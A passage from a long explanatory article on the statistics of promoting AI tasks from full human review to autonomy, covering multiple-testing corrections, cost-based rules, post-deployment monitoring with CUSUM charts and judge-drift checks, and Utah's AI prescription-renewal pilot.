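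The main objection is that the model may be wrong. Gelman and colleagues accept that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model". In the earlier 200-run portfolio, 58% of promotions were false when the prior fitted badly. Benjamini-Hochberg needs no prior, so an auditor can accept its guarantee without sharing the organisation's view of its own portfolio.

Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that making no formal correction is very misleading when researchers screen many weak possibilities. But they consider Bonferroni justified only when real effects are very rare and false positives do vastly more harm than missed findings. They favour multilevel models, but note that these don't determine how harmful each kind of error is.

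### Comparing the costs of failure and review

Suppose that reviewing a run costs $2, and that a failure costs $50 more if it goes out unchecked than if a reviewer catches it. For a task with failure rate f, promotion pays if

f × $50 < $2

which means that f must be below 4%. In general, the break-even failure rate is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a failure. A 95% requirement therefore suits failures that cost 20 times as much as a review. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, each review prevents less harm, and the break-even rate in the example rises to 5%.

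Although f is not known exactly, the expected cost of a run is $50 times the average estimate of f. So when costs are proportional to failures, the organisation needs only a well-fitted shrunken estimate. In the first 400-task portfolio, where tasks are 99% or 90% reliable and get 50 test runs each, tasks that failed once have an expected failure rate of 3.0%. They will cost about $1.50 per run, so promoting them pays, even though 22% of them are unfit. Tasks that failed twice will cost $3.90 per run and should stay under review. The number of tasks matters only because a larger portfolio gives a better estimate.

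The same costs determine how much risk is acceptable for a single task. Promoting a task with 99% reliability saves $1.50 per run, and promoting one with 90% reliability loses $3. Promotion therefore saves money on average if the chance that the task is unfit is below 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 3), or one third. A 10% cap on that chance would make sense if a false promotion lost nine times as much as a correct one saved.

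The table shows what different rules would save in the two example portfolios if each of the 400 tasks ran once a day. Perfect knowledge would save $150 a day in either portfolio.

| Promotion rule | 50 test runs, unfit tasks 90% reliable | 200 test runs, unfit tasks 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% limit | $0 | $127 |
| Cost rule with the correct two groups | $106 | $138 |
| Cost rule with a single Beta distribution | $86 | $101 |

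Benjamini-Hochberg promotes nothing in the first portfolio, so it saves nothing. In the second, the single Beta distribution promotes about 98 unfit tasks, but each loses only 50 cents a day. The Benjamini-Hochberg figures use the 95% requirement from the earlier examples. If the organisation tested against the break-even reliability of 96% instead, the procedure would save only $101 in the second portfolio, no more than the badly fitted prior.

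### When to be stricter

Rare disasters can make the average failure rate a poor guide. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes a loss of $100,000. That adds $10 to the average cost of a run, five times the cost of a review, yet a 200-run test has only a 2% chance of including such a failure. Breaking even would require a disaster rate below one in 50,000, even if the task never failed in any other way. Showing this at the 5% level would take about 150,000 runs without a disaster. Few organisations could run such a test, so it makes more sense to limit the damage, for example by capping the payments the AI can make or requiring human approval for the dangerous step.

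The cost rule also assumes that the organisation can correct its mistakes. If a task with a 10% failure rate goes back under review after 500 runs, the false promotion has cost $1,500 more than reviewing those runs would have. If the AI has permanently deleted records, or if its errors go unnoticed for years, the loss could be far larger.

Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. An organisation might cope with ten false promotions spread over several years but lose its licence if they all caused trouble at once. It would then need to limit the probability of many false promotions in one round, as well as the average number per round. If a single false promotion would be ruinous, the family-wise error rate is the right error rate to control.

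Stricter control also makes sense when there is good reason to distrust the prior. The portfolio may be too small to estimate a prior from, the tasks may be unlike any the organisation has tested before, or the people who choose the prior may want particular tasks to pass. In these cases, each task should qualify on its own results.

### Weighting tasks by severity

If failures do more harm on some tasks than on others, the break-even rate should vary too. With reviews at $2, the requirements would be:

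| Cost of a failure | Break-even failure rate | Runs without a failure needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 14 |
| $50 | 4% | 74 |
| $400 | 0.5% | 598 |

Another method requires the same reliability for every task but gives the more dangerous ones a smaller share of the error limit. The organisation sets a weight for each task in advance, and the weights average 1. Under Bonferroni, it multiplies each task's cut-off by the task's weight. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, it divides each task's p-value by the weight before sorting.

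Weights alone give little protection against severe failures. With 400 tasks, a 10% family-wise limit and a 95% reliability requirement, halving a task's weight raises the number of clean runs it needs from 162 to 176. The lower weight makes a false promotion less likely, but promotion still requires evidence only that the task fails less than 5% of the time. An organisation should therefore first set a higher required reliability for dangerous tasks. It can then put tasks of similar severity in the same family.

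### The price in reviewed runs

The table shows the evidence needed to meet a 95% requirement, first with a single test at the 5% level and then with a Bonferroni correction for 400 tasks with a 10% limit. The last column gives the chance that a task with 99% reliability passes.

| Cut-off for each task | Test runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 5% | 153 | 3 | 93% |
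| 0.025% (0.1 ÷ 400) | 162 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.025% (0.1 ÷ 400) | 394 | 6 | 90% |

Even the 5% level implies a strong preference for avoiding false positives. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) cites a calculation by the economist Aleksey Tetenov for someone who wants to minimise their worst-case regret. A 5% test is right for that person only if they give false positives 102 times as much weight as missed findings. For a 1% test, the figure is 970. In the 99% and 90% example, a false promotion is only twice as bad as a missed one.

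Since a person reviews every run before promotion anyway, a longer test mainly delays the savings. Lengthening it from 153 runs to 394 loses about $360 in savings for a task with 99% reliability. A task with 10,000 runs a month would complete the extra 241 runs in less than a day, but a task with 20 runs a month would need another year, which may make strict control impractical.

### Dividing a limited number of runs

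When reviewers can't test every task thoroughly, testing in two stages gives better results than dividing the runs equally. Suppose they can review 20,000 test runs for the first 400-task portfolio. If they divide the runs equally, each task gets 50, and with one failure allowed per task, the organisation promotes about 91 fit tasks and 10 unfit ones.

The organisation could instead give each task 25 runs and drop those that fail more than once. About 179 tasks would remain, and each would get another 55 runs. If the organisation then accepted at most two failures in all 80 runs, it would promote about 94 fit tasks and 3 unfit ones, using slightly fewer runs overall. The daily saving would rise from $106 to $132. The first 25 runs can count towards the final result as long as the organisation sets both pass rules in advance.

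After a first test, more test runs are most valuable for busy tasks with borderline results. A task with one failure in 50 has a 22% chance of being unfit, in which case it would lose $3 on each run after promotion. Finding out for certain whether it is fit would therefore be worth about 66 cents per future run, or $6,600 a month for a task with 10,000 runs a month but only $13 for one with 20. For a task with no failures, it would be worth about 7 cents per run. A task with five failures is so unlikely to be fit that more testing would hardly ever change the decision.

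### When teams choose which tasks to submit

The share of promotions that are false also depends on which tasks the teams submit. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, model a regulator that announces a test level τ and applicants who know more than the regulator about their own proposals. An applicant pays C to take the test and receives R if the proposal passes.

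A proposal that is certain to be bad passes with probability τ, the test's level, so submitting it is worthwhile on average if τ times the reward for approval, R, is greater than the cost of applying, C. If τ is above C/R, even applicants who know their proposals are bad will apply, and every approval could be false. If τ is below C/R, the decision to apply is some evidence of quality.

In the simplest version, applicants care only about average profit, so they apply only if their chance of passing is at least C/R. The worst case is an applicant who is just willing to apply. If good proposals always pass, that applicant's chance of having a bad proposal is (1 − C/R) ÷ (1 − τ). Multiplying this by τ and dividing by the overall chance of passing, C/R, gives the largest possible share of approvals that are false:

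τ × (R − C) ÷ [(1 − τ) × C]

If a promotion test costs a team $100 from its own budget and promotion is worth $1,000 to the team, up to 47% of promotions could be false at the 5% significance level, and up to 9% at the 1% level. If a central office pays for all the reviews, the team loses nothing by submitting every task, and these limits no longer apply.

Higher rewards also weaken the bound. Shi and colleagues applied a version of it to US drug trials that cost $200 million. At a 5% level, the bound was 20% for drugs that would earn $1 billion if effective and 94% for those that would earn $50 billion. These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many approved drugs don't work.

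*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a case closer to promotion, in which the evidence is a count of successes and applicants choose how many trials to run. Applicants who know they are below the standard do best by running the fewest trials allowed, because more trials cost more and are more likely to expose them. A looser significance level attracts weaker applicants, while a stricter one deters some good ones. An organisation should therefore set the minimum number of runs itself and check whether promising tasks are missing from the submissions.

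Incentives can also determine whether a correction for multiplicity is needed. A team that submits J unfit tasks at level τ can expect τ × J promotions, worth τ × J × R. To make this unprofitable, the level must be no higher than

total cost of testing ÷ (J × R)

Viviano and colleagues show that this gives a Bonferroni correction if the total cost is the same for any number of tests, and no correction if the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests. Published drug-trial costs fall between these two cases. If 5% is the right significance level for one test, those costs imply 3.2% for two tests, 2.6% for three, and never less than 1.4% for any number. A standard correction almost identical to Bonferroni gives 2.5% for two tests and 1.7% for three, and its level approaches zero as the number of tests grows.

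When people review separate runs for each task, costs are roughly proportional to the number of tasks, so this argument supports little correction. When an automated judge can test hundreds of tasks for little more than the cost of testing one, the argument supports a correction much closer to Bonferroni. The argument concerns only the incentive to submit bad tasks and does not account for an honest team's tasks passing by luck.

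*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows that a regulator can do better by offering a choice of tests with different fees. For example, suppose that fit tasks are 99% reliable, unfit ones are 95% reliable and promotion is worth $1,000 to a team. The regulator offers two tests of 153 runs each. One allows three failures and costs the team $350, and the other allows one failure and costs $100.

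A team that is 90% sure its task is fit can expect to gain about $490 from the looser test and $390 from the stricter one. A team that is 40% sure can expect to gain about $50 from the looser test and $120 from the stricter one. The confident team therefore chooses the looser test and the doubtful team the stricter one, even though the organisation doesn't know how confident either team is. A team that knows its task is unfit would lose money on either test. The method depends on teams judging their own chances well, because an overconfident manager would also pay the higher fee and get the looser test.

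## Telling a lucky pass from real decline after promotion

A promoted task that fails more often than it did in its test may have passed by luck. It may also be failing more because the AI, the work it receives, or the way its output is graded has changed. Each cause needs a different response. For example, demoting the task makes sense if it was never fit for promotion, but not if a new judge is marking good work as bad.

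### Choosing the baseline

In the 400-task example, the promoted tasks failed 0.77% of their test runs. At that rate, another 50 runs of each task would produce about 39 failures, and chance would rarely push the count above 50. But the true expected total is about 96, so an alarm set at 50 failures would go off in almost every round even if nothing had changed.

The right baseline is the corrected forecast, which has a 95% range of about 65 to 128 failures, so the alarm should be set at 128. If the fit tasks really did decline and their failure rate doubled to 2%, the total would still exceed 128 about three times in four.

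The Department of Health in England set some hospitals' infection targets from a lucky baseline. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how each hospital trust's target for reducing infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, depended on its number of cases in a single year, 2003–2004. Taunton and Somerset had 23 cases that year, down from 37 the year before. Over the next four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, and it missed its target in three of them. The paper recommends basing such targets on several periods, or applying shrinkage to the baseline if only one period is available.

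### Finding the cause

| Cause | When failures rise | What a check would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky pass | From the first run after promotion | Old and new versions of the AI do equally well on the same cases |
| Changed AI | When a model, prompt or tool changes | The old version does better on the same cases |
| Changed inputs | When the mix of work changes | The same AI does better on older cases |
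| Changed grading | When the judge or reviewer changes | Old outputs get different grades |

If the organisation knows when something changed, it can check whether the failure rate rose at that date. Suppose a task has one failure in the 100 reviewed runs before a model update and ten in the 100 after it. If the update made no difference, the 11 failures would fall at random among the 200 runs, and ten or more of them would come after the update only 0.5% of the time. This calculation is valid only if the date was chosen in advance, because someone who searches the whole record for the sharpest rise will often find one by chance.

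Luck also produces a sudden drop in scores at promotion, because the scores after that point were not selected for being high. The "before" runs should therefore exclude the promotion test.

The date of a change may be unknown. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 commercial model services from 10 providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Several changes can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces spring 2026 complaints about its coding tool to three causes: a lower default level of reasoning from 4 March, a bug from 26 March that kept deleting the AI's earlier reasoning, and an instruction from 16 April to keep answers short. Because each affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

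At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems. It later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the AI's instructions to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. An organisation with a similar problem could reverse the change and check separately whether each task's results recover.

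#### Retesting old cases

A retest should run the old and new versions of the AI on the same cases and compare the two fresh scores, because luck may have inflated the original test score. If a task passed because its test happened to contain easy cases, the AI will keep doing well on those cases and do worse on new ones, which looks like a change in the inputs. Using older cases that were not in the promotion test avoids this problem.

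#### Checking the grader

One update can greatly change an automated judge's results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), moving from one version of Mistral-Small to the next changed 59% of the research proposals ranked in the top 30%, although the prompts and threshold stayed the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of that study's five shifts.

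*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this kind of check into a continuous test. People grade a fixed set of outputs once, and the current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. The outputs and the human grades never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its grades and the human ones. One sequential test tracks the AI's scores and another tracks this gap. If the gap test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the score test does, the method attributes the change to the judge.

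Li's rule correctly identified an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 trials, and a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120. Repeating an ordinary significance test on recent results, a common practice, gave false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. But Li's rule also attributes the decline to the judge when the judge and the AI get worse together, so the organisation should check the AI again after correcting the grading.

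#### Keeping a comparison group

Tasks still under review often use the same model, tools and graders as the promoted tasks. If both groups get worse in the same week, the likely cause is a change to something they share.

However, tasks that failed the promotion test make a biased comparison group because their scores tend to improve on later runs. In the 400-task example, the failure rate rises from 0.77% to 1.90% for promoted tasks and falls from 10.1% to 9.7% for rejected tasks, so promotion would seem to have added 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate. Using only runs from after the test removes this bias.

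The organisation could also randomly choose a few of the tasks that passed and keep them under review instead of promoting them. On average, luck would have raised their test results as much as those of the promoted tasks. A later gap in performance between the two groups would therefore suggest an effect of promotion itself, such as staff sending the AI harder cases.

### Undeserved credit for fixes

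Bad luck causes the opposite mistake. In the 400-task example, about nine fit tasks fail the promotion test, with an average score near 96%. Their true reliability is 99%, so they will score about three points higher on average when retested, and eight of the nine will probably pass. If someone rewrites the AI's instructions before the retest, the rewrite will seem to have worked.

If the organisation applied a useless fix to all 299 rejected tasks and retested them, about 18 would pass, eight of them fit and ten unfit. Reporting only those 18 would make the fix look effective.

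*Health Care Hotspotting* describes a randomised trial of a programme for very heavy users of health services, in which a before-and-after comparison was misleading in this way. Hospital admissions among patients in the programme fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. Readmission rates within 180 days were 62.3% with the programme and 61.7% without it.

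An organisation can test a fix by applying it to a random half of the failed tasks and retesting all of them. The difference in results between the two halves estimates the fix's benefit. If someone demotes a task after a bad week, fixes it and then sees it recover, it might have recovered without the fix.

### Monitoring a task run by run

A sequential test can show whether a promoted task was ever fit. It reverses the earlier promotion bet, so the gambler now bets on failures. The gambler's wealth starts at 1, doubles after each failure and falls to 94.7% of its value after each success. These factors compare a 10% failure rate with a 5% one (10 ÷ 5 and 90 ÷ 95). As before, raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. A task that fails 10% of the time sets off the alarm after about 160 runs on average.

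This test is slow to detect a later decline. After 200 clean runs, the wealth is about 0.00002, and if the task then starts failing 10% of the time, the alarm takes nearly 700 more runs to go off. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn about charts that "build up credit" in this way.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, solves the problem by limiting the credit. For a task with a forecast failure rate of 2%, where the organisation wants to detect a rise to 10%, it works like this:

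1. Start the chart at 1.
2. After a failure, multiply the value by 5 (10 ÷ 2). After a success, multiply it by 0.918 (90 ÷ 98).
3. If the value is below 1, reset it to 1 before the next run.
4. Raise an alarm when the value reaches 100.

Suppose the first 30 runs succeed and then runs 31, 39, 44 and 52 fail. The chart rises to 5 at the first failure, then falls to 2.8 before the second failure raises it to 14. The third raises it to 49 and the fourth to 135, which sets off the alarm. In practice, people usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same result and is why it is called a cumulative sum chart.

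| True failure rate | Average number of runs before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 43,000 |
| 2% | 3,400 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 10% | 51 |

An alarm suggests that the task is doing worse than forecast, but the task may still meet its requirement. For example, a task that steadily fails 4% of the time meets a 95% requirement but will set off this chart fairly soon.

### Fewer observed failures after promotion

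These run counts assume that someone judges every run, but after promotion usually nobody does. If reviewers check a random 10% of runs, detecting a 10% failure rate takes about 510 runs instead of 51. The AI will fail about 51 times in those 510 runs, and reviewers will see only about five of the failures.

The number of recorded failures will also drop at promotion even if the AI hasn't improved. An organisation should therefore track the failure rate among randomly reviewed runs. Complaints are a poor substitute, because if customers report only one failure in five, a task that fails 10% of the time will seem to fail 2% of the time.

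An automated judge can help to fill the gap. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. In its simplest form, the estimated failure rate is

judge's rate on unreviewed runs + (human rate on reviewed runs − judge's rate on reviewed runs)

Suppose the judge marks 4% of 900 unreviewed runs as failures. On 100 reviewed runs, it marks 5% as failures and people mark 3%. The estimated failure rate is 4% + 3% − 5%, or 2%. If the reviewed runs are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased even when the judge is poor, though a better judge makes it more precise.

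The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the starting rate plus a tolerance. For a promoted task, the starting rate has to be estimated from fresh runs, because an estimate from the promotion test would be too low. Averaging since deployment also makes late changes hard to detect. If a task fails 1% of its first 900 runs and 10% after that, its average will not reach 5% until another 720 runs.

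### False demotions

A *false demotion* returns a fit task to full review. Suppose each of the roughly 91 fit tasks promoted in the 400-task example has 1,000 reviewed runs a month, and the organisation demotes a task whenever its CUSUM reaches 100. At one false alarm per 43,000 runs, it should expect about two false demotions a month. Nearly all of the ten or so unfit tasks will be back under review within the first month, so if nothing changes after that, almost every later demotion will be false.

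*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a higher threshold does not remove this problem. If a set of charts has a finite average wait before its first false alarm, it will eventually raise one even if nothing ever changes. If someone waits for that alarm and then reports it, every detection they report is false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that running a separate chart for each stream limits the number of false alarms over a period, but not their share of all alarms.

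Demotions therefore need an error budget of their own, tied to a period of time. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method, an organisation that monitors K tasks for at most H runs each and wants an FDR of at most q demotes the r tasks with the highest charts if each has reached

K × H ÷ (q × r)

The procedure uses the largest r that works. With 101 promoted tasks, 1,000 runs each and a 10% limit, a single task needs a value of about one million, but ten tasks that get worse together need only about 100,000 each. Detecting a 10% failure rate then takes roughly 160 runs for one task and 130 for ten, compared with 51 for the simple chart. The tasks don't have to be independent, provided each chart remains valid given the results of all the others.

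The extra delay lets more failures through, so a lower threshold for starting an investigation and a higher one for demotion may work better than a single automatic rule like Weber and Taneja's. England's health regulator investigated alerts before acting on them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe its system, which could run about 200,000 CUSUM charts on hospital deaths and used a p-value threshold of about 0.001 to keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms. The system produced 85 alerts in the year to July 2008. After checking for problems with the data or the mix of patients, the regulator pursued 42 of them with the hospitals.

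Explaining alerts away can be dangerous too. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust repeatedly blamed its alerts on errors in coding patients' records, but an investigation later found sustained excess mortality.

### Netflix's release tests

Netflix faces a similar problem when it updates its software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the company's *canary tests*, which send a small, random share of users to the new version and a similar share to a copy of the old one. Both versions run at the same time, so a change in user behavior affects them equally. Developers had been repeating tests designed to be run once, which produces false alerts, so the company adopted sequential tests.

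In a 2026 article, Lindon writes that one canary test may track hundreds of measures at once, such as loading times and playback interruptions, so a correction for multiplicity is unavoidable. At a 5% level, a harmless release tested on 300 measures would trigger 15 false alerts on average. Lindon recommends e-BH because the measures depend on one another in complicated ways.

After an alert, engineers still have to work out which lines of code caused it. Lindon suggests that AI agents could do this by repeatedly making a change and running another canary test. Every attempt is another chance to credit a useless fix, so Lindon also recommends online FDR control.

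The side-by-side comparison suits a model update because an organisation can keep the old model on a random share of a task's runs. But Netflix collects its measures automatically from many devices, while judging a run may take a reviewer several minutes. A canary test also shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one, not whether it meets a 95% requirement.

### How much old evidence to keep after a model update

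Discarding all the old results after every update would keep sending tasks back to the start, but keeping them all assumes that the update changed nothing. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what an assessor can safely conclude from confidence that the new system is no worse. If the old failure rate is known and the assessor has confidence c, the highest possible expected failure rate for the new system is

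1 − c × (1 − old failure rate)

With an old rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 6%, which is too high for a 95% requirement. The bound is very cautious because it assumes that a worse system would fail every time, which a few test runs would rule out.

Even if the new version is certain to be no worse than the old one, its range of likely failure rates may be different. Suppose the old version was equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 10%. If the same is true of the new version, 50 clean runs almost rule out the 10% rate, and the expected failure rate falls to 1.1%. But suppose the update would reduce a 10% rate to 3% and leave a 1% rate unchanged. The new version is then no worse in either case, yet the expected failure rate after 50 clean runs is 1.5%, because those runs are much weaker evidence against a 3% rate than against a 10% rate.

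A practical compromise is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. In the earlier portfolio, where reliability follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, a task with 196 successes in 200 runs has an estimated reliability of 97.3%. If each old run counts as a tenth of a run after the update, the estimate falls to 94.0%, and 50 runs without a failure on the new version bring it back to 97.3%. The organisation can base the fraction on how much similar tasks changed in earlier updates.

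The fraction should probably differ between kinds of task. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions stayed stable across models, while tasks that required structured data in a fixed format changed more. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a security check the next day, though the model version had not changed. Even a task that has been stable through several updates therefore needs some fresh reviewed runs.

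## Utah's test of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. The programme covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. The system checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the old label or pill bottle, looks up the prescription in a database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a physician. It cannot start a new treatment or change an existing one.

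Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules while the test runs. The AI gains autonomy in stages, so the programme is in effect a promotion test for real and fairly risky work.

### How the agreement counts cases

Published accounts of the first stage differ. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI may approve others in that class. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also gives the figure as 250 requests for each group of medicines, but *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives it as 250 patients in all.

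The state's contract with the company supports the last version. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and has no separate count for any class.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
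|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The move from Phase One to Phase Two is the promotion, because a physician no longer has to approve each renewal first. Under the agreement, a single decision covers all nine drug classes on the list, including eye drugs, antidepressants and blood thinners, although each class could be treated as a separate task with its own promotion decision.

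It also sets no required values for the Phase One measures it names, which are how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with the AI, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The state can still amend the plan in writing or end the agreement at any time.

Utah's later agreement with a second company, Legion, covers only psychiatric drugs, but it does have pass marks. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI passes only if physicians agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

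The first mark allows four disagreements. If the AI's true agreement rate were exactly 98%, just short of the requirement, it would still pass 44% of the time, and at 97% it would pass 13% of the time. Showing at the 5% level that true agreement is above 98% would require at most one disagreement in 250. The second mark is much harder to pass by luck, since an AI with 98% agreement would do so less than 1% of the time. But those 1,000 renewals will be reviewed only after they have gone out.

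### The dispute and the data so far

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about the programme. It recommended immediate suspension and said that nobody had consulted it before the pilot began, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that the pilot was still in Phase One, with a physician reviewing every refill. That is a good answer to the worry about patients at the time, but it doesn't address what evidence would justify moving to Phase Two. In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review in Phase Two would become "episodic rather than continuous".

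In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill and a physician visit at about day 90. The office based these proposals on clinical judgement about which mistakes would do most harm, not on a count of errors.

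The published results come mostly from the company:

- About three months in, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.
- Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes. The pilot was still in Phase One.
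- From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these figures, and KUER published them on 22 October, according to Nonalgorithmic.

The company has also publicly claimed 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The rise from 91% to 97% does not show that the AI improved, because the two figures may cover different periods or kinds of decision. Both are below the 98% mark for Legion, though the two companies may calculate agreement differently.

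The low completion figure is also hard to interpret. If the AI recommends renewal in 72% of cases but completes barely a quarter of requests, the two percentages probably have different denominators. The request counts don't show how far the pilot has progressed through its phases either, because progress under the agreement is measured in patients, and one patient can make several requests.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises an early commentary that found no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns. How worrying that is depends on how many renewals they reviewed, since 13 would be 2.2% of 600 but 6.5% of 200. These disagreements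 concern individual renewals and do not show that the state was wrong to release any class of drug. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah announced more health care pilots and outside evaluators in October.

### What 250 cases can show

The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations. Their error rates are invented and do not describe any real drug class.

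Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 250 cases. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1.2%

That result is useful for the list as a whole if the cases are independent and the first patients resemble later ones. The first patients may differ, because people who try a new AI service early are unlikely to be typical.

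The same 250 cases provide much less evidence about any one class. Divided equally among the nine classes, they would give each about 28, but some classes would have far fewer, since the blood-thinner class contains only five of the 192 listed drugs.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit | Chance of a clean record if the true error rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (the whole list) | 1.2% | Almost zero |
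| 28 (one of nine equal classes) | 10% | 24% |
| 10 (a class with 4% of the patients) | 26% | 60% |
| 1 (a single drug) | 95% | 95% |

A low overall error rate can therefore hide a high error rate in one class. Suppose ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners, and the AI gets 20% of such cases wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 0.8%. In 11% of such tests, physicians would find no errors, and a rule that allowed four errors in 250 would pass the AI 97% of the time.

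By the end of Phase Two, a class with 4% of the patients would have about 50 cases, and a clean record would lower its upper limit to about 6%. But 40 of those 50 renewals would have reached the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them.

#### If each class had its own 250 cases

The version with 250 cases per class would test each class much more strongly, but multiplicity would then matter. If the AI had a 1% error rate in every class, each class would have an 8% chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one of nine classes had one would be 53%. If each of the 192 drugs had its own 250 cases and the same error rate, about 16 would have clean records, although none was safer than the others.

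If 250 cases produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% for one class on its own. A Bonferroni correction raises that limit to 2.1% for each of nine classes and 3.2% for each of 192 drugs. To limit the FDR instead, the state would first have to decide what error rate is acceptable. If it chose 1%, even a single class would need 299 error-free cases at the 5% level, rather than 250.

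Requiring 250 cases for each of nine classes would also mean 2,250 cases before full release. The AI completed fewer than 67 requests a month from January to September. At that pace, reaching the total would take nearly three years even if patients were spread evenly across the classes, and the rarest class would take much longer if they were not. A simpler compromise would be to release the common, low-risk drugs first and keep reviewing the others, with a higher requirement for drugs where a mistake could be fatal.

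#### Sampling in Phase Three

At that pace, a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals would cover only three to seven cases. If the error rate rose to 5%, reviewers would take three to six months on average to see the first error. More patients would shorten the wait, but a class with 4% of the patients would still have very few cases reviewed. The agreement also calls for "structured sampling" without saying that the sample must be random, although the state does specify randomised sampling for Legion.

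### Pooling the drug classes

Shrinkage would change the estimates most for the rare classes. Suppose error rates vary across classes according to a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and counts as much as 100 cases. A class with ten clean cases would then have an estimated error rate of 0.9%, and its 95% upper limit would fall from 26% to 2.7%.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumption that the classes are alike. The same distribution gives an upper limit of 3.0% before the class has had any cases. A class with one error in ten cases would get an estimate of only 1.8%, which few people would accept for blood thinners without investigating the error.

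Nine classes are also too few to show how much the AI's true error rate differs between classes. Looking at individual drugs doesn't solve this while each drug has only one case. Two errors in 192 single cases would be equally consistent with a 1% error rate on every drug and with an AI that always fails on two drugs and never on the rest. Distinguishing these possibilities requires repeated cases of the same drug, and 1,250 patients would provide six or seven per drug on average.

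The agreement's cardiovascular class contains both flecainide and ordinary cholesterol drugs, so pooling results within that class would mean judging the AI's flecainide renewals partly by its record on statins. Grouping drugs by what a safe renewal depends on, such as a recent kidney test, would probably make more sense. Legion's shorter psychiatric list may be easier to pool, though its drugs can also differ in risk.

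### Agreement with a physician is not the same as safety

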